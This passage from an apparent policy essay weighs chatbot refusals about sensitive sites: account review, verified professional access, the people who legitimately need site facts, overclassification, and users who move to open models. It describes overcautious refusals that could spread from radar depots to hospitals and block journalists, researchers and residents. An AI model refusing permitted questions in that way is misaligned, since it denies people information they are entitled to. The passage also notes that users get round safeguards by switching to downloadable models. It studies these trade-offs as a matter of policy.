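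Anthropic says it used what it learned from the operations it stopped to strengthen its safeguards, and shared intelligence with authorities and other companies where appropriate. Those cases show that reviewing accounts can find some misuse, but not how much it misses or how many innocent users it flags. More sharing between companies would help catch people who spread their questions across several services, but it would also expose more people's private conversations, including those of journalists whose research looks like an intelligence operation.

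### Verified access for professionals

A provider could give fuller answers to people whose identity and work it has checked. O'Brien and colleagues suggest letting a filtered model consult a database of sensitive knowledge only when a trusted user is asking. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) describes another option, in which a developer trains the removed material back into a model. The developer could do this fairly efficiently, but an adversary would find it expensive.

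Verified access to site facts could help soldiers and others whose legitimate questions models now refuse. An emergency planner could ask which parts of the coast would go unwatched if a radar failed, and get an exact answer.

But someone has to decide who counts as a professional. A government planner has an official email address and an employer who can vouch for them, while a freelance journalist or a resident worried about the depot may have neither. A government that controlled the list could also leave out its critics, and spies might use stolen accounts or recruit someone who already has access. These problems would matter less if the provider required verification only for precise, current conclusions and let everyone keep asking about buses and roofs. No published evidence yet shows how well verification would work for facts about sites.

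### Who else needs the facts

People who need facts about a sensitive site are often trying to make it safer or hold its owners to account. An arms-control researcher might want to know what the Dunlin radars can detect and how many there are. A journalist might ask why the coast has only one radar in reserve, and a lifeboat crew would want to know whether anyone is watching the water on a summer Saturday. Residents of Quarry Road might want to know what is in the yard.

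Glen Milner wanted to know how far an explosion at a nearby naval base could reach, and Sean Gorman's map showed financial executives the dependencies in their own networks. The Freedom of the Press Foundation's *FPF's top 10 most urgent FOIA requests* calls the Freedom of Information Act "the only tool the public has" to force government disclosure. If officials and chatbots both withhold information about a weakness, its owner has less reason to repair it, and a capable adversary may find it anyway.

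Restrictions also tend to grow. Klein recalls that in 1956 a Defense Department commission called the secrecy system overloaded. Decades later, Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan described junior officials' habit as "stamp, stamp, stamp." In 2023, the Director of National Intelligence, Avril Haines, was still warning that overclassification undermines trust. Incentives explain much of this. An official who releases something harmful may face blame, but few people notice when a harmless record stays secret. Most of the withdrawals of public data that RAND examined, for example, probably did little for security.

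Chatbot providers have similar incentives. A rule written for radar depots could easily extend to ports, power stations, police stations and hospitals. A chatbot user may get only a polite refusal, whereas an agency that refuses to release a government record has to cite a legal exemption, and the person who requested it can appeal and then sue.

### Where refused users go

Refusals may also fail against the people they are meant to stop, who can use a search engine or download a model instead. Some people who found Claude's safeguards too inconvenient have switched to open models.

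Open models also seem good enough for parts of this work. When Anthropic asked models to locate Twitter users from their posts, the downloadable Kimi K3 had a median error of 26 kilometers, close to the best model's 20. The gap was wider on some other tasks.

The usual reply is that added difficulty still deters less capable people. The University of Nebraska at Omaha study suggests that losing AI's help would set untrained people back, and Lermen and colleagues' results suggest that a search engine wouldn't fully replace it. O'Brien and colleagues are more skeptical. They point out that a model probably adds little when it only looks something up, because a person could use the same search tool. That is convincing for a fact found in one document, but less so when someone has to connect five documents.

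None of this evidence measures deterrence directly. Providers can see that a user stopped asking, but not whether the person gave up or went elsewhere. Researchers could learn more by giving volunteers a question about an invented site, having the model refuse to help half of them partway through, and recording what the volunteers did next and whether they reached the answer.

The benefit of a refusal depends heavily on what the person could do instead. Checking 1,000 depots by hand, at one per weekend, would take about 19 years. Using a capable open model instead of a closed one might sacrifice only a little accuracy. In 2025, O'Brien and colleagues estimated that open models lag closed ones by six to twelve months. If a new ability first appears in a closed model, refusals might therefore protect a gap that lasts one summer, such as Marrowick's, but would only give the owner of a permanent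 weakness some time to fix it.
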